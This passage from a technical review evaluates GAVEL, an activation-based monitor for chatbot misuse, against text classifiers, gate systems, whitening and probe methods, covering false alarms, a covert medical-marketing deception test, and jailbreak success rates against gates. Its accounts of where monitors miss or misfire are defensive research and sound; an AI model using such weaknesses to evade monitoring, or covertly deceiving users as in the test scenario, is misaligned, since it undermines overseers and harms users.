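Another possible reason is that some rules are broad. The phishing rule as written also covers permitted newsletters and adverts that ask the reader to click on something. If these make up many of the 44 conversations, the operator would have to narrow the rule. The thresholds were set using GPT-4.1 dialogues and may also be too low for text unlike them, in which case raising the thresholds would help.

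Rozenfeld and colleagues don't break the false alarms down by rule or element. GAVEL records which elements satisfied each rule, so reading the flagged conversations would do much to explain the false alarms.

### How many alerts would be real

An operator who receives an alert wants to know how likely it is to be a real violation. This is the monitor's precision, the share of flagged conversations that are violations, and it depends on how common violations are:

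precision = (TPR × v) / (TPR × v + FPR × (1 − v))

where v is the share of all conversations that are violations. In the nine-category experiment, one conversation in six was a violation, and GAVEL's precision was about 98%.

Violations are likely to be much rarer in real traffic. Suppose they make up one conversation in 1,000 and the monitor catches 95% of them. A million conversations then contain 1,000 violations, of which it catches 950, and 999,000 permitted conversations that could cause false alarms:

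| False positive rate | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 8.8% (GAVEL on UltraChat) | 87,912 | 1% |
| 3% (category detector on UltraChat) | 29,970 | 3% |
| 0.8% (GAVEL on DialogSum) | 7,992 | 11% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 49% |

At the UltraChat rate of 8.8%, a reviewer would read about 94 flagged conversations to find one violation. This figure depends on an assumed share of violations, and precision would be higher on a service that attracts more abuse. If one conversation in 100 were a violation, about 10% of flagged conversations would be violations.

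If one conversation in 1,000 is a violation, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of the alerts to be real. The experiments are too small to show whether a rule achieves this. A rule that raises no false alarms in 500 permitted conversations could still have a false positive rate as high as 0.6% at the 95% confidence level, and then only 14% of its alerts would be real. Measuring a rate of 0.1% reliably takes many thousands of permitted conversations.

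How much this matters depends on what the rule does when it fires. A rule that stopped the model would interrupt 8.8% of UltraChat conversations, which few operators would accept. That rate could be workable if each alert only triggered a closer look by a language model. The detector that guards Claude escalates about 5.5% of traffic to its second stage, which its designers considered acceptable. Rozenfeld and colleagues present GAVEL as a high-precision layer that can work alongside other safeguards. Judging by its results on UltraChat, it would be more useful as a low-compute first filter, although nobody has tested it in that role.

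### What the comparison isolates

Rozenfeld and colleagues attribute GAVEL's results to composition, which means detecting separate elements and combining them through a rule. But GAVEL's detector also had different training data from the category detector. It learned from short texts that Mistral-7B wrote under instructions to think about one element, while the category detector learned from whole conversations. In a phishing conversation of a dozen exchanges, many tokens have little to do with phishing, so the category detector's training data may have been noisier.

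The category detector also had no harmless conversations to learn from. It was trained to tell nine kinds of misuse apart, and the topic alone is usually enough for that. Emails about bank accounts suggest phishing, and affectionate messages suggest a romance scam. Training didn't discourage the detector from flagging innocent questions about phishing emails, so its 35% false positive rate for phishing is not surprising. GAVEL's detector had no harmless conversations either, so the comparison is fair in one sense. But the detectors at Google DeepMind and Anthropic do learn from harmless examples, and the experiment doesn't show that GAVEL would beat a category detector trained that way. This baseline would have been easy to add, since 500 permitted conversations per category had already been written.

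The test of the rules themselves is also narrower than it looks. The permitted conversations in the tax category are presumably about tax, so nearly all of them meet the "taxation" condition, and only "threaten" can separate them from the scams. Similarly, every permitted conversation about elections should contain "electoral politics", so only "create content" can separate these conversations from violations. For these two rules, the low false positive rate in the main experiment therefore depends mostly on a single detector in each rule.

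The researchers could measure what each condition adds by removing one at a time from each rule and counting the extra false alarms on varied conversations. They could also train a small classifier on the same 23 element probabilities to see whether the written rules do as well.

#### Baselines built for other purposes

Comparisons with the other methods are harder to interpret, because most of them were designed for other purposes. Rozenfeld and colleagues turned CAST into a detector by leaving out the steering and flagging a conversation when its projection onto the learned direction passed a threshold. On e-commerce scams, CAST had an AUC of 0.94 but flagged 96% of the permitted conversations. Its scores separated violating conversations from permitted ones quite well, so the threshold must have been badly placed.

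CAST's AUC on tax scams was 0.08, far below chance, so permitted conversations nearly always scored higher than scams. Flagging low scores instead of high ones would have given an AUC of 0.92. The original method searches for the better direction of comparison. Reversing the comparison in the three categories where CAST did worse than chance would raise its average AUC from 0.68 to about 0.82. This estimate somewhat favors CAST because it uses the test results to choose the direction. Still, the false positive rate of 60% is probably due more to the adaptation than to CAST itself.

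Two other baselines, Circuit Breakers and RepBending, retrain a model so that it refuses harmful requests. To score them as detectors, the researchers asked the retrained model to repeat a harmful prompt. They counted a refusal as a detection and a repetition as a miss. This measures whether the model will repeat harmful text, which isn't quite the same as whether a monitor can recognise a violation.

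The commercial text classifiers enforce their own policies, which cover only some of the nine categories. OpenAI's moderation service caught 99% of the racist conversations and all of the anti-LGBTQ ones with no false alarms, but it caught none of the election propaganda, tax scams, romance scams or e-commerce scams. Its average AUC is only 0.69 because its policies don't cover those categories. An operator who needs to detect them has to use another monitor, so the result supports the case for configurable rules.

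The AUC figures also put some of these methods at a disadvantage. For OpenAI's service and the two retraining methods, AUC and balanced accuracy are almost identical in every category, as happens when AUC is calculated from yes-or-no verdicts instead of graded scores. An AUC calculated that way measures performance at only one threshold, while GAVEL's covers all thresholds.

At least one baseline result can't be right. Google's Perspective, which scores text for toxicity, is reported to have an AUC of 0.08 on anti-LGBTQ content and to have caught 26% of the violations with a false positive rate of 0%. Catching that many violations while flagging almost no permitted conversations would require an AUC of at least about 0.26. Together with the discrepancy for Llama Guard, this is a reason not to rely heavily on the exact ranking of the baselines.

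#### One author for the training and test data

GPT-4.1 wrote the examples that define each element, the conversations that set the thresholds and the conversations in the test. Language models tend to write recognisable threats when asked for them, and GPT-4.1 may use similar phrases in an example of "threaten" and in a tax scam. GAVEL would then score higher on this test than on scams written by criminals or by Mistral-7B itself. This doesn't explain GAVEL's lead over the category detector, which also learned from generated conversations, but it could inflate the results of both. GAVEL's performance on UltraChat, which came from another source, is consistent with such inflation. Rozenfeld and colleagues also measured detection rates on samples from three existing safety benchmarks, though with rules that a separate tool had generated.

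### GPT-4 reading the same conversations

As another comparison, the researchers asked GPT-4 to judge the text of the conversations. In one version, its instructions included the definitions behind GAVEL's rules, and in the other they did not:

| Category | GAVEL TPR | GAVEL FPR | GPT-4 with definitions TPR | GPT-4 with definitions FPR | GPT-4 without definitions TPR | GPT-4 without definitions FPR |
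|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 95% | 0% | 98% | 0% | 91% | 0% |
| SQL injection | 89% | 0% | 99% | 9% | 100% | 0% |
| Delusion | 90% | 1% | 90% | 0% | 84% | 1% |
| Anti-LGBTQ | 100% | 0% | 97% | 3% | 99% | 0% |
| Elections | 99% | 1% | 85% | 30% | 66% | 0% |
| Racism | 99% | 2% | 97% | 5% | 99% | 0% |
| Tax scam | 86% | 0% | 96% | 2% | 100% | 0% |
| Romance scam | 100% | 1% | 95% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
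| E-commerce scam | 90% | 4% | 87% | 2% | 87% | 0% |
| Average | 94% | 1% | 94% | 6% | 92% | 0.1% |

Rozenfeld and colleagues accept that GPT-4 performs about as well as GAVEL here and that reading the text is enough to detect overt violations. Without the definitions, GPT-4 had the fewest false alarms of the three and caught only slightly fewer violations. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a newer model would probably do better. GAVEL's main advantage on these conversations is that it costs much less to run.

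GPT-4's success also suggests that most of these violations are easy to recognise. A monitor's accuracy on them is therefore limited evidence of how accurate it would be on borderline cases, such as a firm letter from a real tax authority.

The definitions changed GPT-4's results most for elections, where it caught more of the propaganda but flagged 30% of the permitted conversations, up from 0%. GAVEL flagged only 1% of the permitted conversations. If GPT-4 applied the definitions correctly, almost a third of these conversations broke the elections rule as written, much as a neutral voter guide would. That would be evidence that GAVEL's "create content" detector responds to something narrower than its definition. But GPT-4 may also have read the definitions too broadly, and we would need human labels for the elements in each conversation to tell which explanation is right.

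GAVEL's detection rates mostly held up when the researchers disguised the harmful content, while GPT-4's often fell sharply. However, GPT-4 caught more of the tax scams than GAVEL in one of the three tests.

### Covert marketing in medical advice

The most promising result for activation monitoring comes from a test in which the model's text looks harmless. Rozenfeld and colleagues instructed a model to promote a particular medical service while pretending to give unbiased advice. They used this rule:

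healthcare ∧ (being deceptive ∨ promoting) ∧ (build trust ∨ role playing)

The dataset has 250 violations and 100 permitted conversations. GAVEL caught 182 of the violations (73%) and wrongly flagged one permitted conversation. GPT-4 caught 61 (24%) and flagged no permitted ones. The difference in detection is far too large to be due to chance. GAVEL's false positive rate is less certain, because one false alarm in 100 conversations is compatible with a true rate of about 5%.

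The researchers take this as evidence that GAVEL detects hidden intent. It may, but either deception or "promoting" satisfies the rule's condition, so a model that builds trust and openly recommends a sponsored clinic could also trigger it. If most detections came from "promoting", GAVEL would have found the advertising without detecting that the model was hiding anything. The published rates are for the whole rule, so they don't show which of the two elements was detected.

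GAVEL may also have had information that GPT-4 lacked. If the hidden instruction was in the model's context and GPT-4 saw only the conversation, attention could have carried the instruction into the activations that GAVEL reads. That would still be useful, for example to a company whose chatbot runs on prompts written by outside clients. But the company could also show those prompts to a text-based judge, which might then do much better than 24%.

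The result would be clearer if the test gave GPT-4 the instruction along with the conversation. It would also help to include permitted conversations in which the model is instructed to mention a medical service and openly tells the user that the mention is an advertisement. If GAVEL did not flag these conversations but still flagged covert promotion, the case that it detects deception would be much stronger.

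### Independent replication

A brief search in October 2026 found no independent replication of these experiments. SC Media covered GAVEL's presentation at Black Hat, but the article describes the method and reports no new test of it. All the accuracy figures for GAVEL therefore come from the group that developed it.

The released code and datasets should make replication fairly easy. The most informative first step would be to run the nine rules, with their thresholds unchanged, on several thousand ordinary chatbot conversations and have people label every alert. This would measure the false positive rate more precisely than the 500 or so UltraChat conversations can, and show which rules cause the false alarms. Testing detection on realistic violations is harder because it requires transcripts of real scams, or new ones written by people who haven't seen GAVEL's examples.

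## Changing a policy without retraining

Rozenfeld and colleagues claim that operators can update GAVEL's safeguards "without retraining models or detectors". This is true when a new policy only recombines elements that the detector already covers. If the policy needs a new element, or the operator changes the language model, someone has to retrain the detector.

### Three changes to one policy

Suppose an online shop runs its customer assistant on Mistral-7B and monitors it with GAVEL's 23 elements. The shop adopts the published rule against e-commerce scams, which fires when a conversation contains personal information, payment tools and at least one of the seven directives. It soon gets false alarms, because its assistant routinely tells customers to enter their address and card number at checkout.

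The shop can edit the rule to keep only the three directives that its assistant should never give:

personal information ∧ payment tools ∧ (download or install ∨ grant or approve ∨ send or transfer)

The new rule takes effect at once, with no change to the detector, but the shop has to measure the new rule's error rates, which differ from the old rule's. Removing alternatives can only make a rule fire less often, so this edit can't add false alarms but can add missed violations. Adding an alternative has the opposite effect.

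The shop can measure the effect of an edit with little computation if it has kept the presence vectors of past conversations, because it can apply the new rule to them without running the language model or the detector. Suppose the old rule flagged 120 of 2,000 permitted conversations and 90 of 100 scams, and the edited rule flags 14 of the permitted conversations and 78 of the scams. The shop might read the 12 scams that the edited rule no longer flags and find that the fraudsters had told their victims to click on a link, in which case it needs a different edit.

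Next, the shop decides that the assistant must not promise refunds, since only staff can approve them. None of the 23 elements covers this. A developer has to write about 300 examples of promising a refund, run them through Mistral-7B to collect activations, and retrain the detector with 24 outputs instead of 23. Collecting the activations takes about three minutes, at 20 tokens per example and the 31.8 milliseconds per token that Rozenfeld and colleagues measured.

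Rechecking the other elements takes longer, because the new texts count as negative examples of every old element. Suppose 60 of the old "payment tools" texts and 40 of the new refund texts mention money going back to a card. Retraining could lower the output for "payment tools" on such texts from near 1 to about 0.6. A rule the shop didn't change could then start missing scams, so the shop has to recalibrate the thresholds and retest every rule.

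A developer could avoid this side effect by training a separate small detector for each element, or by freezing the existing network and training only the new output. GAVEL can work with other kinds of classifier, but Rozenfeld and colleagues didn't test either arrangement.

Finally, the shop replaces Mistral-7B with Qwen3-8B. It can keep the example texts and the rules but not the detector, because the new model represents the same concepts with different numbers. The developer has to run every example through the new model, choose the layers again, train a new detector and set new thresholds. At the same speed as before, collecting activations for the original 6,900 texts one at a time would take about 73 minutes. Fine-tuning the old model would also change its activations, so the developer would have to test whether the old detector still worked.

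| Change | New example texts | New activations | Detector | What to retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombine elements | none | none | unchanged | the edited rule |
| Add an element | about 300 | for the new texts | retrained | every rule |
| Replace the model | none | for all texts | retrained | every rule |

### Which changes GAVEL has demonstrated

The evidence is strongest for replacing the model. Rozenfeld and colleagues used the same texts and rules on Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4B and detected the same nine kinds of misuse on each. Smaller or weaker models sometimes gave noisier activations, but the researchers report that combining several elements made up for the noise.

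They have also added elements. Their rule against covert marketing in medical advice uses five elements, and only "build trust" is on the original list of 23. But they don't report whether adding elements changed how accurately the existing ones are detected. Such a change is the main risk of retraining a joint detector.

The claim is mostly about recombining elements into new rules, which has the least direct evidence. The nine published rules share one detector and several elements, but the researchers chose the elements with those rules in mind and set the thresholds on conversations from the same nine categories. In a proper test, they would fix the detector and thresholds before writing a new rule. They could do this with their existing data by leaving romance scams out of the calibration and then testing the romance scam rule.

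It's also unclear how often recombining existing elements would be enough for a real policy change. With a vocabulary of 23 elements, an operator would probably need to add new ones fairly often.

### From a described scenario to a rule

To reduce the work of adding elements, Rozenfeld and colleagues released a tool that uses language-model agents to write rules and examples. For the shop's ban on refund promises, it would work like this:

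1. The developer describes the scenario in a chat with an agent. The description covers how the customer and the assistant talk, whether the exchange is instructional or conversational, which behaviour to look for, and which constraint the assistant might break.
2. The tool compares the description with the existing list of elements, proposes a rule, and identifies any missing element, here "promise a refund".
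3. A judge model, which is a language model that checks the output of the others, reviews the rule and the new element.
4. The tool writes an excitation dataset for the new element, and a judge model checks that too.
5. In parallel, the tool lists variations of the violation and writes synthetic conversations for testing the rule.

The developer then has to collect activations and train the detector as before.

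A mistake in the first step can affect every later step. If the tool's definition of "promise a refund" includes explaining the returns policy, both the training examples and the test conversations will treat such explanations as violations. The rule will pass its test and then stop the assistant from answering ordinary questions about returns. A judge model using the same definition may well miss the mistake, so someone at the shop should read the definition and a sample of the examples before training.

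Rozenfeld and colleagues tried the tool on samples from three public safety datasets. It generated the elements and rules from descriptions of the datasets, with no manual tuning:

| Test | Source | TPR |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing guidance | PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.76 |
| Political risk | Reasoning Shield | 0.97 |
| Racist content | ToxiGen | 0.91 |
| Homophobic content | ToxiGen | 0.98 |

These results show that the tool can produce elements and rules that respond to text from other sources, but not that the rules are precise. The researchers give no false positive rate, and a rule that flagged everything would score 1.00 in every row. They could have measured false positives on ToxiGen, which also contains harmless statements about the same groups.

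The generated phishing rule missed about a quarter of the violations. The handwritten one caught 95% in the main experiment, but on different conversations, so the gap may be due to the data rather than the tool.

### Classifiers that read the policy

An operator can instead give a language model the written policy along with a message and ask whether the message breaks it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open-weight models built for this, with about 20 and 120 billion parameters. Each returns a verdict and the reasoning behind it. The shop would only have to add a sentence forbidding refund promises. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) accompanied a set of ready-made policies for teenage users, which developers can use as prompts.

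OpenAI tested the models internally by supplying several policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if the label for every policy was right. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that both models beat gpt-5-thinking, one of the company's general reasoning models. According to TechInformed, OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on large labelled datasets can still do better on some complex risks, and that the computing time may rule out checking all traffic. Writing the policy takes some skill, and OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, prepared with the organisation ROOST, gives advice on wording and length.

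Several other guards now accept an operator's policy. *Same Operation, Different Permission*, an October 2026 comparison of guards, includes IBM's Granite Guardian, PolicyGuard and the self-check in NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails. Its control is Qwen3Guard, which has a fixed list of harms.

Adding or deleting a sentence in the policy doesn't guarantee that the verdicts will change to match. *LPG* (2026) tested this with conversations that broke a known rule. The researchers deleted only that rule from the policy, which made each conversation permissible, and checked whether the verdict changed to "safe". It did in 64% of cases for Qwen3-4B and 82% when the same model reasoned first, but in only 36% for DynaGuard-8B, a model trained specifically to enforce written policies. DynaGuard-8B may have learned in training what usually counts as a violation and relied on this even when the policy no longer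 forbade the behaviour.

Deleting a GAVEL rule, by contrast, always removes its alerts, because ordinary software evaluates the rule's formula. The uncertain part of GAVEL is the detector, which may find the wrong elements.

Policies with exceptions and unfamiliar terms are even harder. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested 10 leading language models and 5 configurable guards on individual rules, interdependent rules, and policies that define new concepts. It found the models and guards "far from reliable", especially on the last two. This matters for the shop if its policy gives "refund" a special meaning, such as one that excludes store credit.

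*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests guards on images, but its method would suit any of these systems. Each guard judges the same image under two policies that require opposite verdicts and gets credit only if both verdicts are right, so a guard that always answers "unsafe" scores zero. The benchmark also scores policy types covered by its own training data separately from new policy definitions. SafeGuard-VL-RL-7B scored 62.5 on the first and 39.5 on the second.

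### Splitting the judgement into gates

A classifier given a long policy has to weigh many things in one verdict. *Cognitive Firewall* (Guida, Shikhhamzayev and colleagues, 2026) divides the judgement into four narrow questions, called gates. Before the assistant replies, one gate examines what the request would actually achieve, another checks whether the user claims a special role or permission, and a third looks for gradual escalation over the conversation. The last gate checks the assistant's reply before the user sees it.

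A separate language model, Qwen3 8B, answers each question with one of two labels and a one-sentence reason. The system blocks the turn if any gate returns its danger label, which in GAVEL's terms is a rule that joins its conditions only with OR.

To find out what each gate contributed, the researchers ran every conversation once with blocking switched off, recorded all four verdicts, and worked out afterwards what would have happened without one of them. The shop's replay of old presence vectors uses the same idea. The table shows how often attacks got harmful content from the assistant:

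| Attack | No defence | All four gates | Without the reply gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 45% | 1% | 2% |
| Gradual escalation | 10% | 0% | 4% |
| Goal split into innocent-looking questions | 30% | 2% | 16% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 74% | 14% | 32% |

The full system also refused 8% of 120 harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. It refused 2% without the reply gate, so that gate caused most of the false refusals, though it also did the most to stop the last two kinds of attack. An operator who edits a gate's prompt should therefore measure both missed attacks and false refusals again.

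Guida and colleagues developed the prompts partly on conversations from the test sets, so these results may be better than they would be on new attacks. Attack success on a held-out sample was similar, at 0%, 4% and 14% for the three kinds of multi-turn attack. The researchers didn't measure false alarms on harmless multi-turn conversations, which would be most of the shop's conversations.

To ban refund promises, the shop could add a gate that checks whether the reply promises a refund. Each gate is a separate call to the model, so adding one wouldn't change the results of the others. Replacing the assistant's model doesn't require new training either. When Guida and colleagues switched the assistant to Llama 3.2 3B without changing the gates, attack success was 6% for split goals and 4% for human-written jailbreaks, compared with 28–52% undefended. The method requires three or four model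 calls for each turn of the conversation, and the researchers haven't measured the delay.

### Measuring distance from permitted behaviour

Another approach learns what permitted conversations look like in the model's activations and flags anything too far from them. Rachmil, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs*, take the activation at the last token of an exchange. For permitted exchanges, they calculate the average activation μ and how the activation's numbers vary together. They then compute

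y = W(x − μ)

s = ‖y‖

where x is a new activation. The matrix W rescales the activations so that permitted exchanges vary equally in every direction, a step known as whitening. The score s is the distance from the centre after rescaling, and a score above the threshold counts as a violation.

Suppose permitted exchanges have a standard deviation of 4 along one direction and 0.5 along another. An exchange 4 units from the average along the first direction scores 4 ÷ 4 = 1, and one 2 units from the average along the second scores 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4. With a threshold of 3, the system flags only the second exchange, although it is closer to the average in the original units.

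The researchers used GPT-4o to write 100 examples for each of 12 policy categories, some compliant and some violating. They calculated the whitening from the compliant examples among the first 80 and used the other 20 to choose a layer and a threshold. If half of the 80 were compliant, each calculation used about 40 activations, each containing thousands of numbers. That is too few activations to estimate variation in every direction, so it makes sense that they kept only the 15 main directions.

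The method is called "training-free" because it needs no gradient-based training, but it needs labelled violations to set the threshold, and a changed policy needs new examples. Preparing the whole system took under 30 minutes and cost about $23.

On DynaBench, a benchmark of conversations under written company policies, the method reached an F1 score of 86.0% with Qwen2.5-7B and 66.8% with Mistral-7B. DynaGuard-8B reached 73.1% and GPT-4o-mini 70.1%. The method also wrongly flagged many permitted conversations, 14–16% in the four largest categories and 41% in the category on HIPAA, the US health privacy law, even though its F1 score there was 89%. The published error rates imply that about two-thirds of the HIPAA conversations were violations, far more than a real service would see.

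The threshold also transferred poorly to a new setting. On 50 real records of an airline agent, half of them violations, the method had an AUC of 0.87, but its F1 score was lower than GPT-4o-mini's until the researchers chose a threshold for those records. An operator who moves the method to a new task will probably need to recalibrate the threshold.

Because each category has its own average and whitening matrix, the shop could add a refunds category without recalculating the others. But the system assigns each exchange to the category with the nearest average, so some exchanges that used to fall under an old category could move to the new one. The only explanation for a score is the category and the distance.

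Unlike GAVEL as tested, this method can monitor a model whose activations the operator can't read. A second, open model processes the conversation and supplies the activations instead. In tests by Rachmil and colleagues, the method took 0.03–0.05 seconds per conversation when the monitored model supplied the activations and 0.92–0.98 seconds when a second model did.

### A probe for each company policy

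The Google framework *AASE* includes a technique called Activation Policy Compliance, which trains small probes on paired examples to detect violations of company policies. For the refund ban, the developer might pair a promise of a refund with an explanation of how to request one. If the shop keeps a separate probe for each policy, it can add a new probe without changing the others.

Once the model has computed its activations, a probe adds 0.002 milliseconds. The complete check took 19 to 92 milliseconds, depending on the model, compared with 306 milliseconds for the text classifier Llama Guard 3. *AASE* also reports that its probes still separated the classes well after the researchers compressed the models to four-bit numbers, a common way to save memory.

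The probes' AUCs of at least 0.97 are promising, but pairs written for one policy may not resemble the conversations a deployed monitor checks. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) found a severe version of this problem in other classifiers trained on pairs. With thresholds set to catch 95% of the violations in their own dataset, these classifiers wrongly blocked 80–100% of XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The shop should test a refund probe on ordinary conversations about returns before letting it block anything.

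### The cost of a new rule

The table compares what the shop would need for its refund ban under each approach:

| Approach | Work for the new rule | Explanation of an alert | Reported time or computing | Access to activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | about 300 texts and a retrained detector; only an edit if the elements exist | elements and the tokens that triggered them | 0.21 ms per token | required |
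| Policy-reading classifier | a sentence in the policy | written reasoning | a full model call with reasoning | not needed |
| Gates | a new prompt | the gate's label and a one-sentence reason | 3–4 model calls per turn | not needed |
| Whitening | new examples, averages and threshold | a distance and a policy category | 0.03–0.05 s per conversation; 0.92–0.98 s with a second model | required, but a second model can supply them |
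| *AASE* | new paired examples and a probe | a score for the policy | 0.002 ms for the probe; 19–92 ms in total | required |

The times come from different hardware and inputs, and the accuracy tests used different data, so neither shows which approach is best. All five approaches need to be tested again after a policy change. The written reasons are easy to read, but a language model can give a plausible reason that had little to do with its verdict.

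The choice probably depends mostly on how often the policy changes and how much traffic there is. A shop with a few thousand conversations a day could afford to run a classifier that takes the policy as input, which would let it change its rules at any time. A service with millions would have more reason to take a few days to build a detector that adds almost nothing to the cost of each conversation.

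The shop could also use both methods. It could add the refund ban to a policy-reading classifier the day it decides on the ban, have staff check a sample of the verdicts, and use the checked conversations to calibrate a new GAVEL element. Once the element worked well enough, the shop could make the detector the first stage and the classifier the second, as in the laboratories' systems.

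## Sharing and auditing the parts separately

GAVEL's developers hope that organisations will share safety rules the way security teams share rules for spotting malware. A rule, the definitions of its elements and the excitation texts are plain text, so one organisation can send them to another. The detector is a set of weights fitted to one model's activations, so it can't be used directly with a different model. Two organisations can therefore adopt the same rule and get different results.

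### What can travel

| Part | Where another organisation can use it |
|---|---|
| Rule | Anywhere with detectors for the same elements |
| Element definition | Anywhere |
| Excitation texts | With any model that will revise them |
| Test conversations | Anywhere |
| Saved activations | Only with the same model |
| Trained detector | Only with the same model and the same layers |
| Thresholds | Only with the same detector, and preferably on similar conversations |

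Rozenfeld and colleagues propose a workflow in which a community publishes rules and excitation datasets. A model owner picks some of the rules, edits them, runs the texts from the datasets through its own model and trains its own detector. The owner can mix public texts with private ones, so a bank could add an element for a confidential procedure without publishing the examples.

A shared detector needs the same version of the model it was trained on, since fine-tuning can change the activations. Software may not catch a mismatch. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B both have 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, so a detector trained on one would accept activations from the other and output meaningless probabilities with no error message.

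Shared rules also need consistent names for their elements. In one of their slides, Rozenfeld and colleagues show the rule "stop if c₁ ∧ c₅ ∧ c₆" halting a model that is posing as the US tax authority. In their paper, however, those three elements are "buy", "grant or approve" and "provide or give". The slide is only an illustration, but an organisation that copied a formula without its list of elements could apply the rule to the wrong concepts.

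### The same rules on four models

The rules detected the same nine kinds of misuse on Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4B, which is the main evidence that the texts and rules are portable. Rozenfeld and colleagues conclude that the elements "transfer directly across models", which is true of the text, but each model still needed its own activations and detector.

The chart of results shows weighted accuracy without separate detection and false alarm rates, which makes it hard to tell how similarly the rules behaved. If the measure gives equal weight to violations and permitted conversations, a rule could get the same score on two models while working very differently for an operator. It would score 90% on a model where it catches 80% of violations and raises no false alarms, and also on one where it catches every violation but flags 20% of permitted conversations.

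The detailed results, including the 8.8% false positive rate on UltraChat, are for Mistral-7B. The rate on ordinary conversations may be different for the other three models.

All four models are also small, with no more than about eight billion parameters each, and it's unclear how well the method would work on the much larger models behind commercial chatbots. Some smaller or weaker models have noisier activations, which is a reason to expect larger ones to do better. But a model with stronger safety training may refuse more of the requests to revise a threat or an insult, leaving less usable training data.

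Rozenfeld and colleagues say that the rules compensated for the noise by "acting as an ensemble", but this probably depends on the rule. If noise lowers the chance of detecting each element from 95% to 85%, and the misses are independent, a rule that requires two elements catches 72% of violations instead of 90%. The tax scam rule is of this kind and has no alternatives if an element is missed.

### Why one rule can behave differently on two models

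One reason is that each model writes its own revisions of the excitation texts, so the two detectors learn from different text even when the organisations start with the same dataset. Given "You will regret this unless you pay me", one model may write "Pay me now or you'll be sorry", while a more cautious one writes "I would appreciate payment soon." Both revisions get the label "threaten", so the second detector would learn to classify polite requests for money as threats.

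Organisations could reduce this difference by sharing a checked set of revisions and feeding them to every model after the same instruction, so that the models process identical words. Some revisions might be unnatural for a particular model, so the developer would have to test whether the shared revisions worked as well as letting each model write its own.

The other elements on the list also affect the results, because their texts serve as negative examples. If two companies share a "threaten" dataset but only one also trains on "spread hate speech", a rule that uses "threaten" could give them different results even on the same model.

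Even if both detectors rank texts in the same order, their probabilities may be on different scales, so a threshold that works on one model may miss most threats on the other until the developer sets a new one. But if threats and stern reminders get nearly the same scores on one of the models, no threshold will separate them well, and the developer has to improve the examples, the choice of layers or the detector. The AUC would be high if only the threshold is wrong, and close to 0.5 if the scores are nearly the same.

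Finally, the models may write differently. A model that makes blunt threats is easier to monitor than one that makes the same threats in official language. The rule's detection rate could therefore differ between the models even if the detectors were equally accurate on identical text.

### Converting a detector from one model to another

An organisation might want to reuse a detector without the texts used to train it, for example because another company keeps them private. It could try to translate its own model's activations into the form the detector takes as input.

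A detector built for one model can fail on another, even when both models contain the same information. Suppose each model has only two numbers per activation. In model A, a threat gives (4, 1) and a harmless text gives (1, −3), so a detector that reads the first number scores the threat 4 and the harmless text 1. Model B contains the same information rotated by 90 degrees, so the threat gives (−1, 4) and the harmless text gives (3, 1). The detector from A would now score the threat −1 and the harmless text 3, ranking the harmless text above the threat.

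To find the rotation, the developer runs the same ordinary texts through both models and looks for a matrix M that turns B's activations into A's with the smallest total error:

minimise Σ ‖M bᵢ − aᵢ‖²

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the two models' activations for text i. In this example, M turns (x, y) into (y, −x). It maps B's activation for the threat back to (4, 1) and its activation for the harmless text back to (1, −3), so A's detector works again.

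Real models are unlikely to match this neatly. One may represent a distinction that the other doesn't, and no matrix can restore the missing information. The match may also be poor for threats even when the average error on everyday text is low, because everyday text seldom contains threats. The models may also split the same sentence into different tokens, in which case the developer has to line up words or whole passages.

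The size of GAVEL's input is another obstacle. The detector for Mistral-7B reads 57,344 numbers per token, and a full matrix between two inputs of that size would have about 3.3 billion entries. Matching the 14 layers one by one would reduce this to about 235 million, assuming the layers correspond. If the excitation texts are available, training a new detector is probably easier. Either way, the developer has to set new thresholds and test the result.

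Organisations could avoid the conversion by agreeing on a common open model to process everyone's conversations. They could then share the detector and thresholds along with the rules, since every detector would receive activations from the same model. The whitening method of Rachmil and colleagues can already use a second model in this way. But running a second model takes more time and computing, and it processes the conversation without access to the monitored model's activations. If the monitored model has a hidden instruction that the second model never receives, the second model's activations can't reflect it.

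### A shared conformance test

Organisations that use the same rule need a way to find out whether it behaves the same for all of them. They could agree on a set of conversations with expected verdicts and run each model on exactly the same text. An invented result for the tax scam rule, with 100 conversations of each kind, might look like this:

| Conversations | Should be flagged | Flagged on model A | Flagged on model B |
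|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scams | 100 | 94 | 93 |
| Ordinary tax questions | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Warnings that quote a scammer | 0 | 8 | 71 |
| Threats unrelated to tax | 0 | 3 | 2 |

The third row shows that the detector on model B responds to quoted threats, so an operator who wants to warn customers about fraud shouldn't use it without more work. The first two rows alone would suggest that the models are interchangeable.

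The test should also record which elements each detector finds. Two models can produce the same verdict after detecting different elements, and a fault in the "threaten" detector that does no harm in this rule may matter in another. For the same reason, the organisations should include pairs of conversations that differ in only one element, such as a demand for unpaid tax with and without a threat of arrest.

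Rozenfeld and colleagues generated 14,950 multi-turn conversations that could be a starting point for a conformance test, but the test would need more varied authors and more conversations like those a deployed chatbot handles. It would also need to be large, because showing with 95% confidence that a rule's false positive rate is below about 0.1% takes about 3,000 permitted conversations with no false alarms.

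Publishing the whole test would make it easy for developers to tune thresholds to it, so an independent body should keep some of the conversations private. Because every model reads the same text, the test can't measure how a rule would perform on the text each model generates, so operators would have to check that separately.

### What Snort, YARA and Sigma rules have in common with GAVEL's

GAVEL's rules are modeled on the rules that security teams already share. Snort rules inspect network traffic, YARA rules search files and memory, and Sigma rules search event logs from computers and applications.

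A simple Snort rule might be:

`alert tcp any any -> any 80 (msg:"Fake tax page"; content:"refund-claim.php"; sid:1000001; rev:2;)`

The rule raises an alert when traffic sent to port 80, the usual port for unencrypted web pages, contains the text "refund-claim.php". Its last two fields identify the rule and its revision, so someone who reports a false alarm can say which version caused it.

YARA separates the patterns from the condition that combines them, which is closer to GAVEL's structure:

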